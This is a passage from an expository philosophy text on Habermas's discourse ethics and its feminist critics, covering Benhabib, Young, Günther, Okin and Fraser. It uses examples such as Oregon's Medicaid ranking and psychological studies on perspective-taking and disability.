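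Much of what Amy said about Heinz fits this scheme. She asked whether he could borrow the money, which people need to know before they can apply a norm that permits theft as a last resort. She also feared that his wife would have nobody to look after her if he went to prison, and anyone applying a norm has to consider such consequences. Part of the difficulty for the women Gilligan interviewed about abortion was deciding what sort of life they wanted, which Habermas would call an ethical question rather than a moral one.

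Habermas's reply supports Gilligan's complaint about Kohlberg's scale. If judging a case well takes abilities that Kohlberg did not score, his sixth stage cannot be the highest stage of moral maturity as a whole. The reply gives less support to her view that care is a second way of seeing moral problems, since Habermas divides care among application, self-understanding and motivation. This division loses part of Amy's view. She thought that the druggist was failing to respond to a dying woman in front of him. That is a claim about what he owes her, so it does not belong with questions about the kind of life someone wants. Habermas could express it as a general duty to rescue people when one can do so with little sacrifice. Participants in a discourse might well accept such a duty, but Amy would still want the druggist to respond to the woman herself before he thought about the duty.

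### One quarrel in two steps

In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, Günther gave a fuller account of the distinction between justifying and applying norms. He argued that most objections to universal principles concern how people apply them, not their validity. Critics assume that anyone who accepts a principle must also accept whatever follows from it mechanically in each case. Günther thought this was a misunderstanding, and he used the distinction to defend Kohlberg's theory against Gilligan.

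Günther began with a difficulty in U. Participants are supposed to consider what happens if everyone observes a norm. Taken strictly, this would mean foreseeing the norm's effects in every situation that could arise, which would take unlimited time and knowledge. Günther therefore required participants to consider only the situations they can foresee at present. If everyone can accept the consequences in those situations, the norm is valid. Its validity gives people a reason to follow it, but another valid norm may outweigh that reason in a particular case.

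A second discussion, which he called a discourse of application, begins when somebody has to act. The participants ask whether the norm fits the situation, whether a different norm should be preferred, and whether the circumstances show that the norm needs changing. When people justify a norm, impartiality means considering the interests of everyone affected, but when they apply it, impartiality means considering all the relevant features of the situation, not just the one that suits them.

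The quarrel between Ruth and Daniel can go through both steps. Ruth had asked Daniel to look after her son on a free Saturday, and he had refused. At the first step, the participants examine two rules:

- A friend may decline an inconvenient favour.
- Someone who took help in a crisis should return it when he can.

People who find it hard to say no will support the first rule. Those without relatives, who depend on friends in an emergency, will support the second, but some of them will object that it is too open-ended. They would be afraid to accept help if the helper could demand any favour in return at any time. The participants therefore add that the person helped need not do more in return than the helper could fairly expect. With this addition, everybody can accept both rules. The participants have not yet mentioned Ruth or Daniel, or ranked one rule above the other.

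At the second step, Ruth and Daniel talk about the summer she looked after his daughters, the fact that she has no one else to ask, and the one day a week he is trying to keep for himself. If Ruth will lose her job by missing the shift, the rule about returning help has priority, because she needs the help badly and one lost Saturday is a fair return for that summer. If she wants the extra money for a holiday, Daniel may refuse, though he might offer her a different day. In both cases, the decision depends on facts about these two people, but it is still universal because anyone in the same situation should decide the same way.

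This answers one part of Benhabib's argument from reversibility. She argued that nobody can tell which situations are alike without knowing the people in them, and Günther's account of application includes that knowledge. But he denies that the need for it counts against the norms. Ruth and Daniel need both rules to see what they are arguing about.

### Does particularity enter too late?

Young can reply that the first step is less impartial than it looks, because participants who consider foreseeable situations are likely to begin with those they regard as normal. The manager's rule about lateness, for example, suited employees with cars. Even if a wise manager always excuses the assistant who comes by bus, the assistant still has to ask for exceptions to a rule that other people simply follow.

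People can also consider only the features of a situation that they can describe. If a woman whose boss pestered her in 1965 had asked her colleagues which norm applied, they might have discussed good manners or her employment contract and overlooked what was wrong, because no recognized norm covered it. By applying the existing norms carefully, they would then have concluded that she had no serious grievance.

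Günther's third question addresses this problem, because the participants return to the first step if the circumstances of a case show that a norm needs changing. When three assistants give the same explanation on three mornings, the manager has evidence that the rule is faulty, and the discussion should turn from their lateness to the rule. Under U, the assistants should also have taken part before the rule came into force. Their circumstances come up too late only if the people who justify a rule leave out those it affects or refuse to reconsider it afterwards, which often happens but violates the theory.

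*Equal consideration of all* gives a reason to think that norms must be reopened often. It takes up a debate between the German philosopher Christoph Menke and Habermas, and combines two claims. People always interpret universal norms from within a particular history that they do not fully understand, and political communities tend to exclude some people when they define themselves. Both claims support the view that equal consideration constantly requires an effort to understand individuals, especially excluded ones, on their own terms. If this is correct, the two steps have no final order, because a norm guides the particular case and is equally checked by it. A defender of Habermas can accept this as long as the norm remains open to justification before everyone.

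Günther's scheme is less convincing when different people justify and apply norms, as is usually the case. Legislatures and managers justify rules, while nurses, teachers and parents apply them, so the people who learn most about particular cases tend to have the least power to change the rules. This problem arises from institutions rather than from Günther's logic, but it is relevant to Young's critique, which is about institutions.

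### Did Benhabib misread Habermas?

Wright (2004), in *Particularity and Perspective Taking*, argues that Benhabib's analysis of Habermas is mistaken and that Habermas's theory, properly understood, satisfies many of the conditions feminist philosophers have set for an adequate moral theory. To support this, he compares Habermas's idea of reciprocal perspective-taking with an essay by the feminist philosopher María Lugones.

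In "Playfulness, 'World'-Travelling, and Loving Perception" (1987), Lugones wrote that she had failed to love her mother while she saw her only as a woman whom others used and whom she did not want to resemble. To love her, Lugones had to enter her mother's "world", meaning the way her mother understood herself and the people around her. There she found a person she had not seen before and learned how she herself looked to her mother.

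Habermas's account of U contains a similar idea. He wrote that taking one another's perspectives requires "interpretive intervention" in the participants' self-understanding as well as empathy, and that they must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, including the language they use. In the discussion about ageing parents, a son might call himself devoted because he visits every day. When his father explains that the visits feel like inspections, the son has to reconsider his description of himself as well as his view of his father. Benhabib had said much the same about the interpretation of needs, so Wright seems correct that she and Habermas differ little on this point. But Habermas wrote this passage in the 1990s, after she had made her main criticisms.

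Lugones had a different purpose from Habermas's participants. She travelled to her mother's world because she wanted to love her mother, and she would have gained something of moral importance even if no norm had been at stake. Habermas's participants try to understand one another to find out whether everybody can accept a norm. Once the father and son have agreed on one, they have done what the theory requires, whether or not the visits become more pleasant. Benhabib could grant everything Wright says about perspective-taking and still object that Habermas gives it too limited a role.

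In *Women and the standpoint of concrete others*, Finlayson (2013) went further than Wright. He called Benhabib's distinction between the two standpoints "misconceived" and questioned whether the idea of a separate standpoint of the concrete other, opposed to that of the generalized other, is coherent.

If Daniel moves from one standpoint to the other, he learns that Ruth has nobody else to ask. This affects what he owes her, but he still has to weigh her need fairly against his own, as he would anyone's. On this view there is one moral standpoint, which a person can occupy with more or less knowledge of the people concerned.

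Benhabib has a good answer, because she never wanted anyone to judge from the standpoint of the concrete other alone. She said that every generalized other is also a concrete other, and she drew the distinction to criticize philosophers who had separated the two. If Finlayson is right, she should perhaps stop calling them standpoints, but she could still object that Kohlberg and Rawls tried to judge without the knowledge that judging requires. Finlayson agreed that some of her criticisms are valid, though he thought they needed to be more specific.

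He also doubted that these criticisms have much to do with feminism or help to overcome injustice and patriarchal oppression. The history of the law on rape in marriage gives him some support. Until 1991, English law generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, on the theory that she had consented by marrying him. Opponents of this exemption argued that a married woman has the same right as anybody else to refuse. That argument rests entirely on the standpoint of the generalized other, and nobody had to know a particular wife's life story to accept it.

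Benhabib can reply that the equal right to refuse was not new in 1991, and that people had failed for centuries to extend it to marriage. Her account of how philosophers came to treat the household as private helps to explain that failure. But she also said that the remedy was to bring freedom and equality into the home, and for that she needed the generalized other far more than the concrete one.

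### Okin on choosing behind the veil

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin defended Rawls by revising the usual account of how people reason behind his veil of ignorance. Rawls had said that the parties' lack of interest in one another, combined with the veil, has much the same effect as benevolence, because someone who might turn out to be anybody has to look after everybody. In "Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice" (1989), Okin argued that such a person has to consider each position in turn, rather than think from the position of nobody. She borrowed Benhabib's phrase to describe the people in those positions as the concrete others whom one might turn out to be. Considering their positions takes empathy and a readiness to listen to people with very different lives.

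In *Justice, Gender, and the Family*, published in the same year, Okin described a cartoon of three elderly male judges who are astonished to find themselves pregnant. One suggests that they reconsider their decision. American judges had made such decisions. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), an all-male Supreme Court upheld a Californian insurance scheme that paid workers who were temporarily unable to work but excluded normal pregnancy. The majority found no unconstitutional discrimination against women, reasoning that the scheme distinguished pregnant women from non-pregnant persons and that the second group included both sexes. Someone who did not know whether she would be able to become pregnant would have had a strong reason to reject that scheme.

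Okin thought that Rawls had applied his own idea inconsistently. He had described the parties as heads of families and assumed, without examining it, that the family was just. If the parties really did not know their sex, she argued, they would have to ask whether they could accept a marriage in which the wife did most of the unpaid work and was much poorer than her husband after a divorce. They would also want schools and employers to stop assuming that every worker has someone else at home to look after the children. Okin thus reached one of Benhabib's main conclusions, that justice applies inside the household, using the device that Benhabib had criticized.

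Okin's argument is the best reply to the charge that a general standpoint must be blind to women's lives. Benhabib can answer that it works only because Okin added listening to Rawls's theory, in which the parties have nobody to listen to. If a citizen has to listen carefully to others before she can imagine their positions, the important part of her reasoning happens outside the veil of ignorance and looks much like the conversation Benhabib wanted. Young would add that the citizen decides for herself when she has listened enough.

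But *Geduldig* is an awkward case for this answer. The women who had lost income sued, and the judges knew their circumstances. The majority considered their claim and rejected it, so a hearing alone did not protect them. The judges were deciding what the constitution required, which is a narrower question than what is just. Still, they might plausibly have seen the category of "non-pregnant persons" differently if they had seriously imagined being pregnant themselves. Congress changed the law for employers in 1978, after women's organizations and trade unions campaigned for the change, which suggests that those affected also needed some power.

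### Who decides which interests are generalizable?

Habermas wanted moral norms to express interests that everyone can recognize, and he proposed other ways of handling other conflicts. When interests simply clash, the parties may bargain for a fair compromise. When people disagree about what makes a life good, those who share a way of life can try to clarify what they want. The outcome of a conflict therefore depends heavily on how people classify the interests involved. If the staff at a meeting see the night assistants' wish to leave on time as a claim about fairness, a good reason may be enough to win the argument. If they see it as one preference among others, the four night assistants have to bargain with twenty colleagues and a manager.

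In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas used the distinction between generalizable and particular interests to criticize the powerful, not to protect them. He suspected that governments and businesses present some conflicts as matters for compromise when free discussion would reveal a common interest, and he called such interests suppressed. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he took up Nancy Fraser's example of domestic violence and agreed with his feminist critics that no topic should be excluded from discussion in advance. The participants decide during the argument whether an interest is generalizable.

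Habermas discussed laws for women in the same book. Welfare states had introduced special protection for pregnant women and mothers, and some of these rules made employers less willing to hire women. Well-meaning legislators had relied on conventional ideas of what women need. Habermas concluded that equal rights require the women concerned to say in public which differences should matter for equal treatment and which should not. This conclusion is close to Young's view, but Habermas derived it from the general principle that people subject to a law should also be its authors.

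Gaon doubts that Habermas can be so flexible about the boundary between justice and the good life. She quotes the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who called it Habermas's only protection against ethnocentric aggression. If participants may use their views of the good life to justify norms, a majority could impose its customs and call them universal. Gaon criticizes Habermas for relying on an abstract subject to maintain the boundary, but she thinks he is right to reject Benhabib's proposal to move needs and the good life into moral theory, which on her reading would undo the whole project.

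That conclusion is too strong because, as Benhabib had pointed out, people can open a matter to public criticism without settling it by law. "Housework is a private matter" is also itself a norm about what people may demand of one another, so D applies to it. A wife who works all day and then cooks for everyone can refuse to accept it, and her husband then has to justify keeping the subject out of discussion. Used this way, discourse ethics puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to declare an interest merely personal.

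Young can still ask who will press the objection. The wife may not think her tiredness worth mentioning, or her husband may laugh when she brings it up. The participants decide which interests are generalizable, and some of them benefit from the current classification. A decision reached by ignoring her violates Habermas's principles, but the others can accept those principles and still not notice that they are ignoring her.

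### Common ground

Habermas, Benhabib and Young disagree about generalizable interests, but they all believe that every person counts equally and that treating everyone the same may be unjust. They also believe that nobody may settle moral questions for others who could speak for themselves, and that people can revise their interests in conversation. Okin relied on a device that one person can use alone, but she wanted that person to listen to others first.

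Benhabib rejected U but still belongs to this group because she kept D. Her reply *In Defense of Universalism* (Benhabib, 1994) objects to how Habermas derived U and to U's closeness to utilitarianism. The second objection is hard to sustain, because utilitarians add up gains and losses, which U forbids. Benhabib also observed there that even Richard Rorty and William Connolly, two American theorists who distrusted philosophical foundations, would find some version of universal respect and human rights desirable.

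Later critics have often tried to repair Habermas's theory from within. Paul Healy, for example, wants to rework three of its central ideas, which are symmetrical reciprocity, the expectation of consensus and the reliance on argument alone. He proposes a dialogue that allows several kinds of voice and can change its participants, as a counterbalance to an unqualified universalism.

The remaining disagreement is about what equal respect requires in practice. Everyone in this debate would tell the night assistant's colleagues to put their phones away and listen. Habermas could be satisfied if they then weighed her reasons fairly and changed the rota where it was unjust. Benhabib would add that they should want to understand her even when the rota is not in question. Young would want the night assistants to share the power to decide, because even colleagues who listen with good will may wrongly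 believe they have understood them.

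## Can one person take another's standpoint?

If the day assistants listen to the night assistant, they may then imagine working her shift. Benhabib thought that people can learn to see a situation from someone else's position this way. Young thought that the day assistants would only imagine themselves on the night shift, with their own worries and families. She raised this objection in 1994, in comments on *Situating the Self* in *New German Critique*, and Benhabib replied in the same issue. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (Young, 1997) then explained how people could respect one another without imagining themselves in each other's place.

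### Enlarged thought

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant recommended thinking from the standpoint of everyone else. Someone who calls a painting beautiful means more than that she likes it, but she can't prove it, so she has to consider how the painting would look to other people. The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) believed that citizens judge political questions the same way, which she called "enlarged thought". In a passage that Benhabib quotes, she wrote that even someone who makes up her mind alone is in "an anticipated communication with others" and has to think in their place.

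For Arendt, taking another person's standpoint meant imagining being in their place while remaining oneself, without adopting their opinions or feelings. In a lecture from the 1960s, she imagined looking at a slum dwelling and asking herself how she would feel if she had to live there. She thought her judgment might differ from the inhabitants', because time and hopelessness might have dulled their outrage.

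Benhabib asked for more than this by turning enlarged thought into a reversal of perspectives, which requires people to reason from the other's point of view and be sensitive to the other's voice. In *Universalismo interativo e mentalidade alargada em Seyla Benhabib*, Frateschi (2014) explains that Benhabib wanted to reconcile universal principles with attention to context. On her account, a person who judges well works out what a general principle means in a particular situation, rather than simply classing the situation under a rule. If Daniel considers how Ruth sees his free Saturday, he may realize that she would call his refusal ingratitude, and so better understand what he has done.

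Benhabib thought taking another person's standpoint was an ordinary skill, which parents teach when they ask a child how she would feel if somebody did that to her. Matos (2024), in *Os impasses da reversibilidade de perspectivas*, quotes a 1992 passage in which Benhabib says that thinking from the perspective of others means knowing how to listen to them or, when their voices are absent, imagining a conversation with them. Young objected most to the imagined conversation.

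### Arendt and the parents of Little Rock

Arendt's own attempt to imagine someone else's position shows how such attempts can go wrong. In September 1957, nine Black teenagers tried to enter a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, that had admitted only white pupils. Newspapers printed a photograph of one of them, Elizabeth Eckford, surrounded by a screaming white crowd. In "Reflections on Little Rock" (1959), Arendt asked what she would do if she were a Black mother. She answered that she would fight segregation laws but would not want to push her child into a school where other people did not want her. She would feel that she had become involved in an attempt at social climbing.

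As a Jew who had grown up in Germany, Arendt knew people who had tried to gain acceptance by becoming like the majority, and she saw the parents in Little Rock the same way. The novelist Ralph Ellison replied in an interview that she had no idea what went on in their minds. He said the parents wished the problem did not exist, but they knew that their children would have to live with white hostility and that life would be even harder for the children if they did not learn to master their fear and anger. Arendt wrote to him in 1965 that she had failed to understand this ideal of sacrifice. Matos adds that she had apparently confused Eckford with Dorothy Counts, a girl who faced a similar crowd in Charlotte, North Carolina.

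Benhabib later wrote that Arendt had projected her own history and identity onto the people involved. But Matos points out that Benhabib treated this as a failure to practise enlarged thought properly, and did not ask whether the method itself makes such mistakes likely. Matos also describes how Benhabib, who came from Turkey to study at Brandeis University in 1970, was almost offended that African and African American students sat together in the cafeteria. She began to understand their reasons only through later friendships at Yale.

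Both women learned from other people what they had not worked out alone, which supports Young. But Ellison, who had grown up in Oklahoma and lived in New York, was not a parent in Little Rock either, and he could still explain the parents' view well enough for Arendt to recognize her mistake. People can therefore understand positions they do not occupy, if they know enough about them.

### Why Young thought places could not be exchanged

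Young used the term "symmetrical reciprocity" for Benhabib's ideal that people respect each other by imagining themselves in each other's place. She objected that nobody can do this and that trying to can cause harm.

Her argument that this is impossible starts from Hegel's view, which Benhabib shared, that people become who they are through their relations with others. A mother's view of her daughter includes having brought her up, and a daughter's view of her mother includes having depended on her. To take her daughter's place, the mother would have to set aside her own view of the relationship and adopt her daughter's. But she has only ever encountered her daughter's view as the girl's mother. Their relationship is reciprocal because each has helped to form the other, but for the same reason their positions are not interchangeable.

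This proves only that nobody can completely exchange places with another person. Most mothers still understand a good deal of what their daughters think.

Young's argument about harm is more important. She thought that when privileged people put themselves in the place of others, they bring along assumptions from their own lives. Her example in 1994 was the dispute over Clarence Thomas, whom President George H. W. Bush had nominated to the Supreme Court. In 1991 the law professor Anita Hill, who had worked for Thomas, told a Senate committee that he had sexually harassed her. Some white men doubted her because they thought they would never have put up with such treatment and gone on working for the same man. Many white women said that they understood her, but critics answered that they knew little about what sexual accusations meant between Black women and Black men, after a history of rape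 and lynching. (Hill and Thomas are both Black.)

The men were clearly projecting. They imagined themselves in Hill's office and left out what a young woman at the start of her career had to fear if she complained. Young said that only the other person's ability to point out such a mistake can correct it. She also thought that people who believe they have already imagined someone's point of view will enter a conversation defensively, because they do not expect to hear anything new.

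### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1997 Young added an example from health policy. Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans, left out many people below the poverty line. In 1989 Oregon's legislators set out to reform it by insuring all of these people, and planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how many to fund, starting from the top. The 1991 list had 709 entries, each pairing a condition with its treatment, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

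To rank treatments, the commission had to estimate how much good each one did. Ervin's *Who gets to live?* reports that it used a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians about the quality of life of people with various conditions. Respondents scored each condition from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Doctors estimated how likely each outcome was with and without treatment. The benefit of a treatment was the expected score with it minus the expected score without it.

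The effect of such scores is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| What the treatment does | Benefit if life in a wheelchair scores 50 | Benefit if it scores 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a patient who will recover completely | 100 | 100 |
| Saves a patient who will need a wheelchair | 50 | 90 |
| Prevents paralysis in a patient who would survive anyway | 50 | 10 |

If the public thinks badly of life in a wheelchair, the formula gives less value to saving someone who will need one and more value to preventing paralysis. More accurate scores would therefore help some patients and disadvantage others.

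According to Young, many able-bodied respondents said they would rather be dead than blind or in a wheelchair. She concluded that they had projected their own fears onto disabled people rather than imagining disabled people's point of view. Her version probably overstates what respondents said, since a person can give a condition a low score without preferring death to it. But her main criticism still applies, because most respondents were guessing about lives they had never led.

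In August 1992 the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused Oregon the permission it needed. His department said the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 because it rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's. The department criticized the commission for turning stereotypes about disability into numbers. It also objected to the low ranking of liver transplants for alcoholics and of life support for the smallest premature babies.

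Defenders of the plan had a reasonable answer to part of this. The list ranked treatments, not people, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to an operation as anyone else. The commissioners had also moved many entries by hand after the calculation, and it is hard to say how much the survey affected the final order. Oregon dropped the survey results and revised the list, and the Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993.

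Besides relying on imagination, the commission had held public hearings, where disabled people could testify, and about a thousand Oregonians had attended community meetings on the values that should guide the ranking. But most of those at the meetings worked in health care, and very few were on Medicaid. The people with the most to lose from the list were largely absent, which Young would have called external exclusion.

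Individual doctors make similar judgments without a survey. In *Feminism and Disability*, Reynolds and Silvers describe Reynolds's brother Jason, who had muscular dystrophy, cerebral palsy and hydrocephalus, and who loved country music and vanilla ice cream. More than once, the family overheard doctors and nurses asking why they went on caring for him. Shapiro (2020) reported in *So Why Were Disabled People Denied Care?* that in the spring of 2020 a hospital in a small Oregon town denied a ventilator to a woman with an intellectual disability who had COVID-19. According to the report, a doctor cited her "low quality of life" and wanted her to sign a form allowing the hospital to withhold care.

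### Questions, wonder and humility

In Young's alternative, asymmetrical reciprocity, people recognize each other as equals while accepting that they cannot exchange places. It begins with what Young called moral humility. Ford (2004) explains in *Considering the Standpoints of Differently Situated Others* that a person with this attitude assumes she cannot see things from the other's perspective and waits to learn by listening.

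Young thought that theorists of communication had paid too little attention to questions. In Habermas's account, participants mainly make and defend claims. Someone who asks a question admits that the other person knows something she does not, and gives him a chance to raise matters she had not thought of. A commissioner in Oregon might have asked a man who uses a wheelchair what he would most like Medicaid to pay for. The man might have mentioned a better wheelchair or an attendant in the mornings, and nobody could have learned that from his score for paralysis.

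Listening also takes what Young called wonder, an "openness to the newness and mystery of the other person". Wonder includes being able to see one's own position as strange. If the man in the wheelchair says that his legs trouble him less than the steps at the post office, the commissioner may begin to notice how many steps she climbs without thinking. Young knew that wonder can be dangerous, because people can treat others as exotic or become merely inquisitive about them.

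She compared respectful communication to giving presents. Someone who receives a book and immediately hands back an identical copy has in effect refused it. A good return gift is different and comes later. In the same way, people who respect each other do not have to offer matching stories or say they know exactly how the other feels.

Young kept the phrase "enlarged thought" but used it for what people learn by hearing one another's accounts, not for what they imagine on their own.

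Humility has a drawback that Young discussed less. A manager who says she could never know what night work is like may be showing respect or excusing herself from thinking about it. She also leaves the explaining to the night assistant, who may be tired of it. La Caze, in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, finds problems in Young's use of wonder and the gift, and argues that self-respect complicates asymmetrical reciprocity. This matters most for people whom others habitually ignore. If they start every conversation by doubting their own understanding, they may accept descriptions of themselves that they ought to reject.

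### Benhabib's reply

In *Em defesa do universalismo*, the Portuguese translation of her 1994 reply, Benhabib answered that Young had misunderstood the word "symmetry". Benhabib had meant that people have equal standing as subjects, not that they mirror one another, which would be absurd because concrete individuals are by definition different. For her, reversing perspectives means anticipating, more or less, what the other person will do and how she feels about a question. It does not require getting inside her head. People do this constantly, and Benhabib thought social life would be impossible otherwise.

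Her example was a teacher, who has to know roughly what her pupils do not know and which steps will puzzle them. A good teacher also has some idea of how she appears to them. Ford, writing about the training of teachers, uses the relationship between teacher and pupil to support Young. Teachers often felt at ease in school themselves. They knew its rules, agreed with most of them and spoke its language, so a teacher who relies on memories of her own school days may badly misjudge a pupil for whom school is a place of risk.

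The two examples are compatible. A teacher can usually predict which line of a proof will confuse a class, because she has seen where earlier pupils got stuck. She is less likely to know why a boy never answers questions, and her own happy memories may mislead her. She can imagine a pupil's standpoint well where experience with pupils has already corrected her.

Ford also draws on Lugones, who describes how people outside the mainstream have to "travel" between social worlds to get by. People completely at ease in one world may never feel a need to leave it. This suggests that people are not equally able to take another's standpoint. A cleaner in a law firm may know fairly well what the partners expect and what annoys them, since her job depends on it, while they may know nothing about her. Young's warning is then most relevant to the partners.

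Benhabib also argued from the way people form their identities. Anyone who tells the story of her life also hears the voices of others who would tell it differently. If other people are already present within me, she asked, why should it be so difficult to recognize them outside me? But I mostly carry within me what they think of me, or what I suspect they think. A son may hear his father's disapproval for the rest of his life and still know little about his father's fears.

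She argued more persuasively that if men could not take women's perspectives into account, they could never learn what is wrong with sexism. She drew the opposite conclusion from the Hill–Thomas hearings, which she saw as the first proof that a significant feminist coalition across racial lines had become possible. She accused Young of extreme nominalism, by which she meant treating each point of view as closed to every other.

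Young had not gone that far, since she believed that people can learn about others' perspectives by listening. She had asked Benhabib to distinguish between adopting another person's standpoint, reversing perspectives with that person, and taking that person's perspective into account when making a judgment. Benhabib called the request plausible and agreed to it, as long as it did not commit her to nominalism or to the idea that each group has one fixed perspective.

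Benhabib also limited the use of imagined conversations. People sometimes have to act before they can ask anyone, and then they should consider how those affected would see the matter. She thought this happens most often among family and friends. But norms of justice for a whole society are legitimate only if those concerned participate as widely as possible. By this standard, Oregon could not justify its list by what healthy people imagined, so she and Young should have agreed about the case.

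Benhabib and Young's remaining disagreement was mostly about what to assume before the other person has spoken. Benhabib trusted people to understand one another roughly and revise their ideas later, while Young wanted them to start by assuming that they did not understand. Matos still sees an impasse in Benhabib's position, because millions of citizens cannot all talk to one another, and a theory of modern democracy seems to need the imagined dialogue that Young had shown to be unreliable. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* (2016) tries to combine the two views, arguing that recognizing another person requires a sense of both likeness and difference, and an imagination that is constructive rather than projective.

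### Imagining compared with asking

Psychologists have tested whether trying to take another person's perspective helps people understand that person better. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments in "Perspective Mistaking" (2018). They told some participants to adopt another person's perspective and compared their accuracy with that of participants who were not told to. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from false ones, detecting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would prefer.

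Most people the researchers asked beforehand expected the instruction to help, but it did not do so consistently. Overall, it made participants slightly less accurate, if it had any effect, and it sometimes made them more confident. In the final experiment, participants who could talk to the other person before making their predictions became more accurate, while those who only imagined the other's perspective did not.

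These results support Young's advice to ask, but they do not fit her explanation of why imagination fails. The instruction made participants rely less on their own views, so they projected less, but they had nothing better to replace those views with. A day assistant who stops assuming that the night assistant is like herself, for example, may fall back on a stereotype of night workers.

The benefit of conversation is not very surprising, because people who can ask someone for her opinion only have to remember the answer. Most of the tasks were also very unlike moral disputes. The experiments do not show whether imagination helps people use what they have already heard, which is closer to what Benhabib had in mind.

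Imagining another person's situation can also change how people feel without teaching them anything about that person. In 1997 the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues played students an interview with a young woman in serious trouble. Students who tried to imagine how she felt reported more sympathy than those who listened objectively. Students who imagined how they themselves would feel in her place also reported sympathy, but they were more distressed. Young had reason to distrust imagination as a source of knowledge, but less reason to do without it, because sympathy may lead people to ask questions they would otherwise not have asked.

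### Patients and outsiders

Medical researchers have found large differences between what patients think of their lives and what others expect them to think. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues surveyed 233 emergency doctors, nurses and technicians, who treat patients in the first hours after a spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent imagined that they would be glad to be alive after a severe injury of this kind. Among 128 people who had such an injury, 92 per cent said they were glad to be alive. Some of those who found life unbearable may have died before the researchers could ask them, but this could hardly explain the whole difference.

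Patients might claim to be happier than they are, so Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people small computers and had them record their mood at intervals for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people. Healthy people predicted that they would be much more miserable on dialysis, because they did not foresee how much they would adapt to it.

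Physically simulating a disability can make such misjudgments worse. Arielle Silverman, Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven had blindfolded students carry out everyday tasks. Afterwards, these students thought blind people less capable of working and living independently than did students who had not simulated blindness. They mistook the first minutes of becoming blind for what being blind is like.

But imagination can also improve with the right help. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to remember a painful experience and consider whether their feelings about it had weakened over time. Afterwards they rated life with paraplegia more highly. They had used their own experience, as Young feared people would, but a more relevant part of it, which is perhaps a constructive use of imagination.

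Despite these findings, patients' ratings can still be wrong. Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with former patients whose surgeons had closed the opening. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did, so a person may be unable to return even to her own earlier standpoint. Both groups had first-hand experience, and it is not obvious which of them a health commission should believe.

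A woman who has become used to dialysis may be as cheerful as her neighbour and still want a new kidney. Arendt's worry about the slum also applies here, since people sometimes stop being angry about conditions that others ought to change. If a government found that wheelchair users were content, it could not use this as a reason to leave the steps at the post office.

Someone who hears that a patient is content should therefore still ask her what she would change, and should not assume that she has merely resigned herself. If the doctor in Oregon had read all these studies, he could have corrected his low opinion of life with a disability and better estimated how people in the woman's situation tend to feel. But 8 per cent of Gerhart's patients did not say they were glad to be alive, and the doctor could not have known from the percentages what this woman wanted. Respect would still have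 required him to ask her, with help from someone she trusted if she found the question difficult, because the treatment was hers to accept or refuse.

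## Which differences count: individuals, groups and cultures

A doctor can ask his patient what she wants, but Oregon's commissioners were making rules for everyone with a given condition and could not get to know each person. Legislators and managers are usually in the same position. To account for differences between people, they need to know which differences matter for the rule and whom to ask. Benhabib's concrete other is an individual with her own life history. Nancy Fraser and Young thought that politics also has to consider people as members of groups, although people may then mistake one member's views for the whole group's.

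### The collective concrete other

Suppose a bus company gives its drivers three days' paid leave when a member of their "immediate family" dies, and defines this as a spouse, parent or child. One driver, Miriam, comes from a community in which women often bring up their sisters' children. When the aunt who raised her dies, Miriam can get the leave by writing "mother" on the form. If she explains instead that her aunt raised her, the company will refuse because its definition does not include aunts.

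In *Toward a Discourse Ethic of Solidarity*, a comment on Benhabib's essay, Fraser (1986) argued that dominant groups have more control than others over the "means of interpretation and communication". She meant the official vocabularies in which people press claims, the accepted ways of telling a life story, the kinds of argument that settle disputes, and the gestures that convey authority. Members of other groups can adopt the dominant vocabulary, which distorts their experience, or develop their own, which institutions ignore, and some do both.

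Fraser thought this was a good reason to prefer discourse ethics to Rawls and Kohlberg, because participants in a discourse may question the vocabulary itself. Miriam and her colleagues could ask why the company defines "immediate family" as it does. But Fraser doubted that Benhabib's concrete other was much use in politics, because Benhabib had described it mainly in terms of love, care and friendship, and most citizens are strangers to one another.

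A manager who knows Miriam well might give her the three days as a kindness. He would be responding to her as an individual, but the next driver would face the same form. Fraser therefore proposed the standpoint of the "collective concrete other", from which people regard one another as members of groups with their own histories, customs and ways of interpreting needs. From this standpoint, the manager would see that the form is based on one way of life and that other drivers share Miriam's problem.

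Fraser developed this standpoint from Benhabib's account of identity, in which people draw on a shared language and culture to interpret their needs and tell their life stories. She shifted Benhabib's emphasis from the unique person who results to what that person shares with her group. She called the corresponding ethic an ethic of solidarity and placed its norms between those of intimacy and those of formal rights. For Fraser, being autonomous means belonging to a group with enough control over the means of interpretation for its members to participate on a par with others.

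This definition makes a person's autonomy depend too much on her group. Miriam's community might persuade the company to recognize aunts as family but itself refuse to recognize the woman she lives with. Fraser knew that members of a group do not all agree. She wrote that solidarity among women had barely begun to form, and that anyone who tried to infer its content from women's present experience would probably describe only some women.

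In 1992 Benhabib adopted Fraser's phrase "collective concrete others" and described civic friendship as a way to understand them. She added that neither a political theorist nor a moral agent can do this alone, because people discover a society's range of perspectives only by taking part in its public disputes. This answers Fraser's complaint that the concrete other belongs to private life. But Benhabib also insisted that individuals can challenge their situation in the name of "future identities and as yet undiscovered communities". If Miriam's relatives deny that her partner is family, she can appeal to a principle that nobody around her accepts yet.

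### Interests, opinions and perspectives

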